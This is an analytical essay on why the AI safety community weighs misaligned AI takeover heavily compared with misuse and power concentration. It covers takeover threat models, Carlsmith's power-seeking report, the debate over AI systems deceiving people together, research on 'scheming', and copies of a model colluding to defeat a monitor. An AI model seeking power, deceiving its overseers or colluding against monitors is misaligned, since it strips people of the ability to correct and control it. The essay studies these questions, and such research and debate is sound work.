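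If a fast takeoff gives one agent a decisive strategic advantage, the outcome depends on that agent, but the share of the risk that comes from misaligned takeover depends on two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the leading system has goals its makers didn't intend and takes control. The second, b, is the chance that the makers use the system to ruin the future if it obeys them. Takeover's share of the risk is then m / (m + (1 − m)b). If m is 50 percent, the share is 91 percent when b is 10 percent and 67 percent when b is 50 percent. If m is 20 percent and b is 50 percent, the share is 33 percent.

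In the 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that a good singleton could, among other things, prevent a state, an elite group or an individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage "such as superintelligence" and using it to harm everyone else. He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. Rivals can overtake or invade a badly run country, its people can leave, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. None of these safeguards exists if there is only one power, and surveillance and mind control might make that power permanent.

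In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether humans with such an advantage would use it. The United States briefly had the only nuclear weapons after 1945 and didn't try to conquer the world with them. He suggested that human organisations hold back because they dislike large gambles, have members who disagree, and worry about what their own people will do, and that these reasons might not restrain an AI. This is a reason to set b below m, but it becomes weaker once obedient AI can replace the officers and officials who might refuse.

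Yudkowsky's chapter has less on this. He divided failures into technical ones, in which the AI doesn't do what its programmers expect, and philosophical ones, in which they try to build the wrong thing. His example of the second kind is a programmer who builds an AI to implement communism, sincerely believing that it will make people happy. He added that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil or unusually stupid. That's a fair warning to well-meaning programmers, who were presumably most of his readers. A programmer who wants to be dictator fits neither category well, because he would get what he wanted.

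In 2014 Bostrom also devoted a pessimistic chapter to outcomes with several powerful AI systems. Machines could push wages below what people need to live on, leaving humans dependent on capital or charity. Competition could favour minds that work all the time and enjoy nothing. He warned that a singleton could still form later, after a period with many rivals. Most of these outcomes don't require the AI systems to rebel.

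The founding texts therefore contain most of the dangers that the community later gave less weight to, but no estimate of b and no argument that b is small enough to ignore. This may be partly because of the order of the problems. If nobody can make a superintelligence do what its makers want, the makers' characters hardly matter, so anyone who thinks m is close to 100 percent can leave b for later. That position is consistent, but it depends on the claim that alignment is extremely hard. A fast takeoff strengthens it only by giving people fewer tries.

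### The case without a fast takeoff

In the late 2010s several researchers who still worried about takeover stopped relying on the sudden jump. Christiano's "What failure looks like" begins by rejecting the picture of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. His two scenarios unfold over years as many systems spread through the economy, and the 2020 survey used both. Tom Adamczewski described the change in a 2019 essay, *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He observed that some writers had dropped the sudden jump but kept the focus on alignment, while others pointed to dangers such as misuse and war that don't involve alignment. He asked people who prioritised AI to say which of these arguments actually motivated them.

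The most careful restatement is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, written for the funder Open Philanthropy. He focused on systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand how power would help them. He divided the argument into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Claim | Probability in the draft |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
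| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities of the six claims multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall figure to above 10 percent in 2022. A fast takeoff isn't one of the six claims. It would make the fifth more likely, but so would other things, and a reader can reject a fast takeoff without rejecting the report.

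Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's draft for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) that its scenarios still depend on either "foom" or many AI systems deceiving people together for a long time. Without one of the two, he expected humans to correct the problem. He argued that society keeps Amazon in check even though it has enormous power and goals that differ from humanity's, and that competing states check one another. Misaligned AI would likewise appear in a world full of other AI systems that could fight it. If it started to win, the US Navy could stop shipments of computer chips and missiles could destroy its data centres. He also put the first claim at 25 percent, not Carlsmith's 65, and thought an AI that took power might well have better values than ours, so he would halve the chance of catastrophe. If Carlsmith's other numbers stay the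 same, those two changes bring the total down to about 1 percent, before any allowance for how easily humans could correct the problem.

Carlsmith answered with an analogy to chimpanzees, which have lost control of their future to humans as a group, even though no single human has taken over the world and humans compete with one another all the time. He imagined a world run by many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They hold one another in check, but people can't compete with any of them. The systems needn't conspire to fail in the same way, because if nobody knows how to align such systems, everyone who builds one builds a misaligned one. He also doubted that deception was strictly necessary, because if a system is profitable enough, people may use it even knowing that it would grab power.

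This answers the charge that the argument logically requires a sudden jump. But Carlsmith has to replace the old premises with the premise that humans, together with whatever AI they can control, won't stay competitive with the AI they can't control. He agreed that this was probably the main point of dispute. Humans might keep up through better cybersecurity, control of computing hardware or existing armies, but he regarded those mostly as temporary fixes. Aschenbrenner had much more faith in them. Nobody in 2021 had good evidence either way. Carlsmith's argument didn't require a singleton, but he still thought it plausible, at a range of takeoff speeds, that one actor would turn a realistic lead into a decisive strategic advantage.

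Aschenbrenner also argued that if most of the danger comes from long-lasting, coordinated deception that people can do little to prevent, they should work on other risks, such as China getting advanced AI first. Carlsmith agreed that it matters how much people can reduce the risk, but his report covered only the size of the risk.

The gradual version also makes the outcome harder to attribute to misalignment. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum), noticed that people had begun to speak of humanity "losing control of its future" instead of AI quickly killing everyone. He doubted that humanity had ever had such control, since nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting or that slavery would become common. He offered three more exact versions of the worry: that even the most powerful people will have unusually little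 influence over their lives, that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or that humanity will miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future. All three could happen even if AI does roughly what its users intend. Garfinkel's comparison was the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics rather than bad bomb design.

A commenter replied that AI might be humanity's only chance to take control, and that misaligned AI would permanently destroy that chance. This connects misalignment to the third version, but it doesn't make misalignment the only way to waste the chance. Garfinkel said that someone who had thought solving alignment was nearly sufficient should now value coordination work relatively more. He still thought the future could turn out very bad and alien.

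The case for takeover gained new premises after the sudden jump lost favour. One is Carlsmith's competitiveness premise, which people can debate using evidence on cyber defence or on how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. People in the field also revised the specific scenario, and most respondents to the 2020 survey had come to think a single-superintelligence catastrophe less likely. But the new arguments support a broader conclusion, a gradual loss of human influence with many causes, which people often still call "takeover". Part of the weight they still give takeover may really belong to competition, weak institutions and bad choices by people.

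Garfinkel also suggested why concern might persist even if each argument for it is shaky. People may start out assigning a probability of roughly 10 percent to each of many frightening possibilities, then become less worried about those they can study well. Climate scientists have tested models and a long historical record. Those who study misaligned AI have had to rely on analogies, abstract arguments and systems that may differ greatly from future ones, so it's hard for them to become confident that the risk is small, even if it is. He considered it reasonable to remain more worried about a danger one can't rule out. This would better explain why the community ranks takeover above climate change than why it ranks takeover above power concentration, which is at least as hard to model.

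### AI systems that do AI research

Recent work has revived a form of the fast takeoff argument, using economic models instead of the reactor analogy. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a very large number of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the feedback loop for Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assuming that AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed.

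Eth and Davidson's key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research put into it doubles. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who produce research faster. If r is 1.5, each doubling of total research takes about 29 percent less time than the one before, and progress accelerates until it meets some limit. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 percent longer, so progress slows down. Eth and Davidson thought r could well be above 1. The main objection is that researchers need computing power to run experiments, not just ideas, and the number of chips is fixed in this scenario.

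Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated that if AI systems came to do all the research, such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one, and only about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. Even ten years of progress in one is slower than the week in Yudkowsky's scenario, but these speeds may still be fast enough to matter. If a company that is six months ahead suddenly moves three times as fast, its lead becomes equal to 18 months of progress at the old pace, and at ten times the speed it becomes equal to five years. The lead would be smaller if rivals stole its models or automated their own research soon after. Hanson's point about leaks is still the best reason to doubt that the lead would last.

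The revived premise, like the old one, applies equally to humans and machines. An AI that hides its goals could use the lead to take power, and so could the executives who own it, a route that Forethought's report on coups takes seriously. *How to make the future better* describes a slower route, in which a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim resources in space, gain perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, and outgrow everyone else without using force. Evidence that AI research is speeding up should therefore raise estimates of both dangers. A forecaster who assigns AI takeover a larger share of the risk because of this evidence would also have to expect the faster pace to hurt alignment more than it helps ambitious people, for example because safety researchers would have months instead of the years they had counted on.

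## Founder effects and path dependence in a research field

The AI safety community first justified its concern with takeover by predicting a fast takeoff, and the concern persisted after that prediction lost support. This may be because the newer arguments for it are good, or because researchers kept a concern they inherited. Economists call the second possibility *path dependence*, and they have long disagreed about what evidence would prove a case of it.

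### What a claim of path dependence says

The QWERTY keyboard layout suited early typewriters, whose type bars jammed. Typists learned it, firms bought the keyboards typists knew, and new typists learned the layout firms had. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this loop kept QWERTY in place long after the jamming had stopped, although better layouts existed. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a general form. If a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, small early accidents can decide which of two rivals wins the whole market, and the winner need not be the better one.

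Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied in 1990 that there was only weak evidence that QWERTY's best-known rival was better. If they are right, an accident of history may explain why people type on QWERTY, but nobody is much worse off for it. So a feature can be path dependent without being a mistake.

A research field is path dependent if it would look different today had its early events gone differently and the evidence stayed the same. Calculus is path dependent in its notation but not in its mathematics. Newton and Leibniz developed it independently, so the mathematics would have arrived without either of them. But British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for more than a century while the rest of Europe used Leibniz's, and that difference depended on who had taught whom.

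A *founder effect* is a lasting feature of a field that comes from the interests of the few people who began it. The term comes from biology. If a few birds settle an island, their descendants carry whatever genes those birds happened to have, including some that are rare on the mainland. In AI safety, Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote the early texts, and the field worries about takeover. A claim of path dependence would add that if historians of dictatorship had written those texts instead, today's researchers would give takeover a smaller share of the risk, even with the same knowledge of AI.

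### How a founder's interests spread

The most obvious way a field's founders influence later researchers is through their writing. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many of the most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with leading them to join the field. Someone whose first text on AI risk is about a single runaway machine may keep picturing that scenario even after rejecting the argument for it.

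Mentors pass on interests too. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Mentors with that many applicants can easily favour people who already share their interests. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger.

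The field also depends on a few funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the publication is part of the network it describes. Concentrated funding can entrench a field's priorities, but it can also change them quickly. Replacing QWERTY would have required millions of typists to switch together, whereas one large funder that came to fear coups more than rogue AI could redirect hundreds of researchers within a few years.

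The effect of a field's vocabulary is harder to trace. If the main forum and many job titles contain the word "alignment", a lawyer who studies emergency powers may not realize that her expertise is relevant. The AI Alignment Forum also admits people only after they have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators don't consider professional alignment work sufficient for membership.

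These effects could influence how likely researchers think takeover is, as well as how much they work on it. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language experiments of fifty years ago. A small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the scheming papers, and the group warns that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. If that happens, some of the apparent evidence for takeover would come from researchers' existing belief in it.

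The article documents ties of money, friendship and marriage, but it can't show what anyone would have believed without them. It also suggests that outsiders helped create the field's isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". This left alignment researchers with few people to learn from except one another.

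### A model of copying

Arthur explained path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level determined by early luck. A research field in which newcomers copy existing members works the same way. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

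Suppose a field has ten founders, nine of whom work on takeover, and each newcomer adopts the focus of an existing member picked at random. The first newcomer has a 90 percent chance of choosing takeover, and the expected share stays at 90 percent however large the field grows. The share in any one field can drift, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points by the time the field has 1,000 members. None of this depends on the true probability of takeover, so the expected share would stay at 90 percent even if the evidence supported a much lower share.

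Now suppose that a fraction *e* of newcomers ignore their colleagues and follow the evidence, which supports a share of 50 percent. If the current share is *s*, the next newcomer chooses takeover with probability (1 − *e*)*s* + 0.5*e*. That is lower than *s* by *e*(*s* − 0.5). In a field of *n* people, one arrival changes the share by roughly 1/*n* of that difference, so each arrival closes a fraction *e*/*n* of the gap between the field and the evidence. Over the whole period of growth, this gives

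remaining gap = original gap × (final size ÷ original size)^(−*e*).

If *e* is 0.2 and the field grows from 10 people to 1,000, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16, because 100^(−0.2) is about 0.4. About 66 percent of the field then works on takeover.

| Newcomers who follow the evidence | Share on takeover at 1,000 people | Share at 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 82% | 78% |
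| 20% | 66% | 60% |
| 50% | 54% | 51% |

The gap shrinks only as the field grows, so a field that stops growing keeps its bias indefinitely. When *e* is 0.2, each tenfold increase in size removes about 37 percent of the remaining gap.

The result also depends on whom people copy. If the 80 percent who copy take their focus from the founders' books instead of a random colleague, each newcomer has an 82 percent chance of choosing takeover (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the share stays near 82 percent no matter how many people join. A reading list that nobody updates would therefore preserve the founders' emphasis better than a chain of mentors, each of whom may have shifted focus slightly.

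The model leaves out people who change their minds after joining, as most respondents to the 2020 survey had done about the single-superintelligence scenario. Such changes would close the gap faster if people were responding to evidence, but not if they were just adopting their colleagues' views.

If 66 percent of people in a field work on takeover, copying may have held the share above 50 percent, or everyone may have followed evidence that supports a 66 percent share. The share is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding people whom the founders influenced less and seeing whether they think differently.

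### Wei Dai's list

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who was among the field's early writers, attempted something like this comparison. Dai, in *Wei Dai’s Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, listed three of Yudkowsky's founder effects that he considered harmful and still present:

- The main plan is to race to build a friendly AI before someone else builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, is a solved problem, and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is the most important open philosophical problem in the field.
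- Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers can solve the necessary ones along the way.

Dai said he had argued against the racing plan from the start, but had argued less strongly against the other two ideas. He wondered whether he had held back because he benefited from them, since he was already interested in decision theory and the field treated that interest as important. He also noted that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change the racing plan. If the plan has survived its author's change of mind, people aren't simply deferring to his current views.

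One commenter strongly disagreed with the list. They thought people should try to build a friendly AI as fast as possible while trying to ban unfriendly ones, because even good governance only provides more time and the final solution has to be technical. The commenter also thought the philosophers had lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now provides. On this view, the supposed founder effects are mostly correct beliefs that people could have reached without Yudkowsky.

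None of the three items includes the claim that the field gives takeover too much weight compared with misuse or power concentration. The racing plan comes closest, because it rests on the assumption that unfriendly AI is the thing to beat. But Dai objects to the race, not to the fear of unfriendly AI behind it. The plan would also worry someone who cares about power concentration. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) once had a plan that would probably have disempowered some governments.

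In another post, Dai criticised early AI safety people for paying too little attention to the possibility that nobody can solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. If he is right, they were too optimistic about preventing takeover, which is a reason to give it more weight. He also takes other dangers seriously, including concentration of power, which he thought the economics of advanced AI might favour no matter what people do. But he feared that a new movement to solve those problems would repeat the old overconfidence. His list is good evidence that a founder can shape a field's plans and philosophical tastes, but it doesn't support the claim that Yudkowsky inflated the field's estimate of takeover risk.

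### Was decision theory a fluke?

Decision theory is a better test case, because Dai made an explicit counterfactual claim about it. MIRI treated the subject as central. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presented it as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. One worry was that an AI with a flawed decision theory might give in to threats, or fail to cooperate with other AIs that could predict its choices.

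Dai later called this central place a fluke. He meant especially updateless decision theory, his own proposal, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. He reasoned that in most possible histories there is no one like Yudkowsky, or that person has no special interest in decision theory. As evidence, he pointed to groups over which Yudkowsky had less influence. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have little interest in decision theory as a safety problem, and academic philosophers, who do study decision theory, showed little interest in the updateless version.

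One person replied that many of these questions become obvious once people think about digital minds and simulations, so similar ideas would have become popular anyway. They added that safety staff at AI companies do discuss the subject, for instance when they ask whether copies of a model would collude to defeat a monitor. Dai answered that this sounded like a side interest compared with the old view that people must solve decision theory completely before building a superintelligence. Someone else pointed out that before large language models, researchers could reasonably suspect that intelligence had a simple mathematical core, and decision theory was a natural place to look for it.

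A history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, partly supports the replies. It describes a shift in the 2000s from speculation about the future towards more formal reasoning with decision theory and probability, and notes that AI research as a whole was moving the same way. So the general interest in idealised agents probably didn't depend on Yudkowsky.

Dai's recollections are stronger evidence for the narrower claim. Yudkowsky held back his own theory as a test, gave hints, and asked his institute's staff to work it out. None of them came close before Dai posted his version. Dai had thought about both AI safety and decision theory, but he hadn't connected them before he saw the hints. He accepted that someone might eventually have invented something similar, but expected it would have been one idea among many.

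The two sides are compatible if path dependence affects some features of a field more than others. People would probably have studied rational agents in any case, but the standing of one particular theory may well have depended on one man's tastes. Similarly, a field concerned with advanced AI would very likely have worried about takeover without Yudkowsky, since Turing and Good wrote about machines escaping human control decades before he did. But the early history doesn't settle how much weight the field would have given takeover relative to human tyranny.

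### Critch's complaint about single systems

A criticism from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who joined the field early, bears more directly on how the field divides its effort. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) reviewed existing research areas by how much contributing to them might reduce existential risk. He said about half his motivation for writing it was a concern that progress on alignment wouldn't be enough to keep humanity safe.

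Critch sorted research areas by how many humans and AI systems they involve. Alignment research usually involves one of each, which he called "single/single". Many people and institutions will have many AI systems, and these could endanger everyone even if each system did what its user wanted. He scored each area out of ten for its neglectedness and for how much it helps prevent existential catastrophe, but stressed that the scores were subjective.

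| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning one user's preferences | 1 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 |
| Holding AI systems and their makers accountable | 8 | 7 |

Neglect therefore doesn't explain his low opinion of preference learning, which he thought barely helpful in its own right. According to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a related report he worked on, a further danger is that solving some single/single problems could speed up the release of powerful systems into a world that hasn't prepared for many of them interacting.

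A commenter on Critch's post defended alignment, arguing that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants and that helping developers control what their systems try to do directly reduces this risk. The commenter added that well-aligned assistants could help people understand and repair their institutions. Critch replied that making everyone more powerful doesn't make society healthier and might hasten its collapse. He wanted systems built to fit into society, with features such as transparency and visible fairness. He also said he attributed the largest share of existential risk to problems other than individual systems having the wrong goals.

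That is a claim about probability from someone who knew the founding arguments well, and it shows that the community's channels don't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Another reader connected it to power concentration, arguing that if researchers learn to align an AI with its user but not with society as a whole, a small minority may gain absolute power and abuse it. Critch seemed more worried about outcomes in which nobody gets what they want.

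It is less clear whether the focus on single systems is a founder effect. It fits the founders' picture of one superintelligence that decides the future. But Critch regarded work on one person and one system as a sensible first step, and compared it with AI researchers' habit of building capable systems first and thinking about their social effects later. Scientists often begin with the simplest case and stay there too long, so the field might have focused on single systems whoever had founded it.

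### What insiders said in interviews

The most detailed evidence about inherited beliefs comes from 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean (2024) published them in *Big Picture AI Safety* for the research organisation FAR.AI. He chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and couldn't get an interview with anyone from MIRI, so the counts don't represent the whole field.

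Seven interviewees accepted the misaligned takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean counted only views that people raised, so the other eight didn't necessarily disagree. One of the sceptics, Alex Turner, thought language models were good at working out what people mean, and expected an AI to take over only if a human asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and that of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5 percent. Takeover makes up about a sixth of those two risks combined, compared with the half that was typical in 2020.

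Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That many would be surprising if the founders' prestige held the field together. But people can reject an argument and still accept its conclusion. Jamie Bernardi, for example, thought that if an AI did seek power, it might have learned to do so from humans rather than through instrumental convergence. A critic could say that this is an inherited fear with a new justification. It could equally be an ordinary correction, since Bernardi's explanation implies a different prediction about which training data would be dangerous.

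Evan Hubinger defended the early theorists by arguing that when MIRI did much of its work, no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. This explains why the founding work was abstract better than it explains why it focused on misalignment. Without advanced AI, researchers couldn't experiment on misaligned systems, but they could still have studied how past rulers lost the support of their armies and what would happen if machines replaced the soldiers.

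Eight interviewees called the field too insular. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how AI systems could learn social rules, argued that many researchers misunderstand norms and values because they don't consult social scientists. She feared that untrustworthy AI would destroy confidence in banks, courts and other institutions until the economy collapsed. Her example suggests that people trained in other fields worry about different catastrophes, though one interview can't show how common this is.

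Four interviewees complained of too little independent thought, and Turner spoke of "hero worship" of the field's leading thinkers. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. If so, researchers can't measure *e* in the copying model by asking people whether they formed their own views, because someone who absorbed an opinion from a course or a mentor may sincerely remember working it out. They would learn more by asking newcomers to estimate each risk before they start the standard reading list, randomly assigning some of them a different list, and asking again a year later.

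## Neglectedness and how it can pass for probability

Even people who don't copy others may work on takeover for a reason that has little to do with how likely it is. Effective altruists often advise people to look for problems that few others work on, because the tenth researcher in a field usually adds more than the ten-thousandth. This was a strong argument for working on technical alignment when hardly anyone did, but the argument only concerned where one more person could do the most good. People who hear for years that takeover is the best problem to work on may come to believe that it is also the most likely catastrophe.

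### The framework and its formula

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, first developed this framework around 2013. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula in late 2014:

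good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The three terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. One newcomer increases the staff of a 10-person field by 10 percent and of a 1,000-person field by 0.1 percent, so the neglectedness term is a hundred times smaller in the larger field.

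The probability of a catastrophe belongs in the first term, because solving a problem with a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation does twice as much good as solving one with a 5 percent chance. Neglect has its own term, so anyone who also raises their probability estimate because a problem is neglected counts neglect twice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that the informal version of the method can lead to double counting, and recommends the formula partly for that reason.

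The units in the formula cancel, so it is true by definition, and showing that extra people become less useful as a field grows requires a further assumption about diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, though he called it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one. It states that B = k log R + c, where B is the benefit, R is the resources, and k and c are constants. Every doubling of resources adds the same benefit, and one more unit adds about k/R. He argued that people tend to start with the problems that take the fewest resources to solve, and he pointed to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially.

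### How the same rule can reverse its advice

Suppose two catastrophes are equally bad and equally tractable. Under logarithmic returns, the value of one more person working on either is proportional to its probability divided by the number of people already working on it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Period | Catastrophe | Probability | People | Probability ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
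| Early | Takeover | 5% | 10 | 0.5% |
| Early | Misuse | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Later | Takeover | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Later | Coup | 5% | 50 | 0.1% |

In the early period, misuse is twice as likely as takeover, but an additional person does fifty times as much good working on takeover. In the later period, takeover is twice as likely as before and twice as likely as a coup, but an additional person does ten times as much good working on coups. Someone who joined the field because of the first comparison should, by the same reasoning, advise today's students to work on something other than takeover.

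Headcounts determine the result of both comparisons because they vary much more than the probabilities do. People who take two catastrophes seriously may disagree by a factor of two or three about their relative probability, but one field can easily have a hundred times as many people as another.

Tractability could overturn either result. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the problems people analyse differ in tractability by only two or three orders of magnitude. Its reasoning is that if doubling the resources gives a 10 percent chance of solving a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Most solvable problems are probably easier than that. But a 20-fold difference is well within this range and would be enough to make the thousandth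 alignment researcher more useful than the fifty-first person working on coups.

The logarithmic rule is also least reliable when a field is very new, which is when people most want to use it. Cotton-Barratt cited a study of scientific fields that found that returns in young fields were closer to the square root of the number of contributors. If that applied to all the fields in the table, takeover's early advantage would be five to one instead of fifty to one, and the later advantage of coups would be just over two to one. The advice would still reverse, but a modest difference in tractability could then cancel the reversal.

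It is also hard to decide whom to count, since courts and journalists make coups harder too. 80,000 Hours recommends counting only people who work on a problem deliberately, then giving the problem a lower tractability score if others are already solving much of it. It adds that neglect is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. A field may be empty because everyone who tried it found nothing useful to do.

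The early argument for working on alignment, that few people were doing it, was always likely to weaken with time. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, recommended doing work on existential risks early, other things being equal, partly because he expected more people to work on them later, as they now do. Alignment and control now have about 25 times as many people as power concentration. If the two problems are equally bad and equally tractable, takeover would have to be about 25 times as likely as power concentration for the next person to do equal good in either field. So neglectedness can explain why people entered alignment research twenty years ago much better than it can explain why they enter it now.

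### Answering an easier question

The framework tells people where to work, so it could distort their probabilities only if neglectedness got into the estimates. This could happen through attribute substitution, a common mental shortcut in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing. Estimating how likely takeover is compared with misuse is hard because it requires imagining decades of future history. A researcher can more easily say which problem matters more, since she already decided that when she chose her career. If she answers that question instead, and her answer takes neglectedness into account, her probability estimate will too.

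The community's vocabulary makes this easy to do. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky discussed the danger that AI makes one country or coalition far more powerful than the rest. He feared that this concern was "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI", though still very important. "Overrated" could mean that the danger is less likely than people think or that it gets too much of their attention. Karnofsky's reasons were about attention. He thought people get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. A reader could accept both reasons and still think a disastrous imbalance of power is quite likely.

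Critch has complained of a related misunderstanding. When he says that alignment isn't the most valuable thing for the next person to work on (what he calls "on the margin"), alignment researchers seem to think he is telling them not to work on it. One reader replied that this was understandable, because Critch had advised the next deep-thinking researcher not to try to make alignment easier, which sounds much the same.

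Substitution probably has not had a large effect on the more careful estimates. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave the heavily studied superintelligence scenario no more probability than the others. They would have rated it higher if they had just been reporting what their field treated as important. The survey covered each scenario separately, which probably helped. People who casually mention "the main risk from AI" are more likely to mix the two questions.

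### Quoting the risk if nobody acts

People who want more alignment research have good reason to ask what would happen without it. The answer is a conditional probability, and it misleads when people repeat it without the condition. If someone compared Christiano's 50 percent for takeover without any preventive effort with the 24 points he gave to all other catastrophes, takeover would make up about 68 percent of the total instead of 48. That comparison would be unfair because the 24 points are for a world in which people keep trying to prevent wars and terrorism.

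A figure from Rohin Shah shows how a condition can change as people repeat it. Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he gave an interview that appeared as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. According to the summary, he guessed that there was an extremely rough 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from "current longtermists". (Longtermists are people who give priority to the long-term future.)

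*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* gave a 90 percent chance that AI systems would be safe "without additional intervention", which could mean that nobody at all does anything more. A commenter noticed that the AI Impacts interviewer had asked something slightly different, which was how likely things were to go well by default "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Under that wording, companies and governments could still do plenty of safety work, so the remaining 10 percent is a different risk in each case.

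Another reader objected when people called Shah's 90 percent unusually high, because nobody had shown what other safety researchers thought. The reader feared an information cascade, in which people raise their own estimates because they believe respected colleagues have high ones. A conditional estimate quoted without its condition could start such a cascade.

More recent figures depend on similar conditions. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if people remain reckless. He meant this as a fairly hopeful view of a badly managed situation, but a listener who remembered only "fifty-fifty" would mistake it for his overall forecast.

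This habit tilts the comparison toward takeover only if people treat other dangers differently, and they probably do. Forecasters who estimate the chance of a dictatorship normally assume that courts, voters and soldiers will go on resisting one, and few ask how likely it would be without that resistance. Alignment researchers often have to explain what their work is for, so they have more reason to describe a world without it.

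### Choosing a number that is high enough

Someone who wants to justify a grant or a career only needs to show that the probability is above some minimum. A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 report complained that effective altruists had often published lower bounds of this kind. The reader's main example was a 2016 article in which Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would transform society within twenty years, without any upper bound. The reader acknowledged that a lower bound is easier to defend and is "sufficient for the set of actions we're currently trying to justify". But people who see only the lower bound never learn the author's real estimate, and they remember the low number.

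The same reader cited an 80,000 Hours summary from 2017 that put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1 to 10 percent. The reader claimed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10 percent chance of losing much of the future's value because nobody solved the technical problems. Another commenter doubted this and offered to bet against it.

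If the complaint is right, this habit makes published estimates of takeover too low, so it can't explain why the community gives takeover so much weight. But it does show that people sometimes choose which number to publish for its effect. Carlsmith agreed that low numbers can mislead, but he also saw a risk of "high-balling for the sake of erring on the side of caution". He wanted to keep what people should focus on separate from their best guesses about probability. His own estimates at the time ran from 0.1 to 40 percent, a range wide enough that an advocate could find an honest-sounding number in it for almost any purpose.

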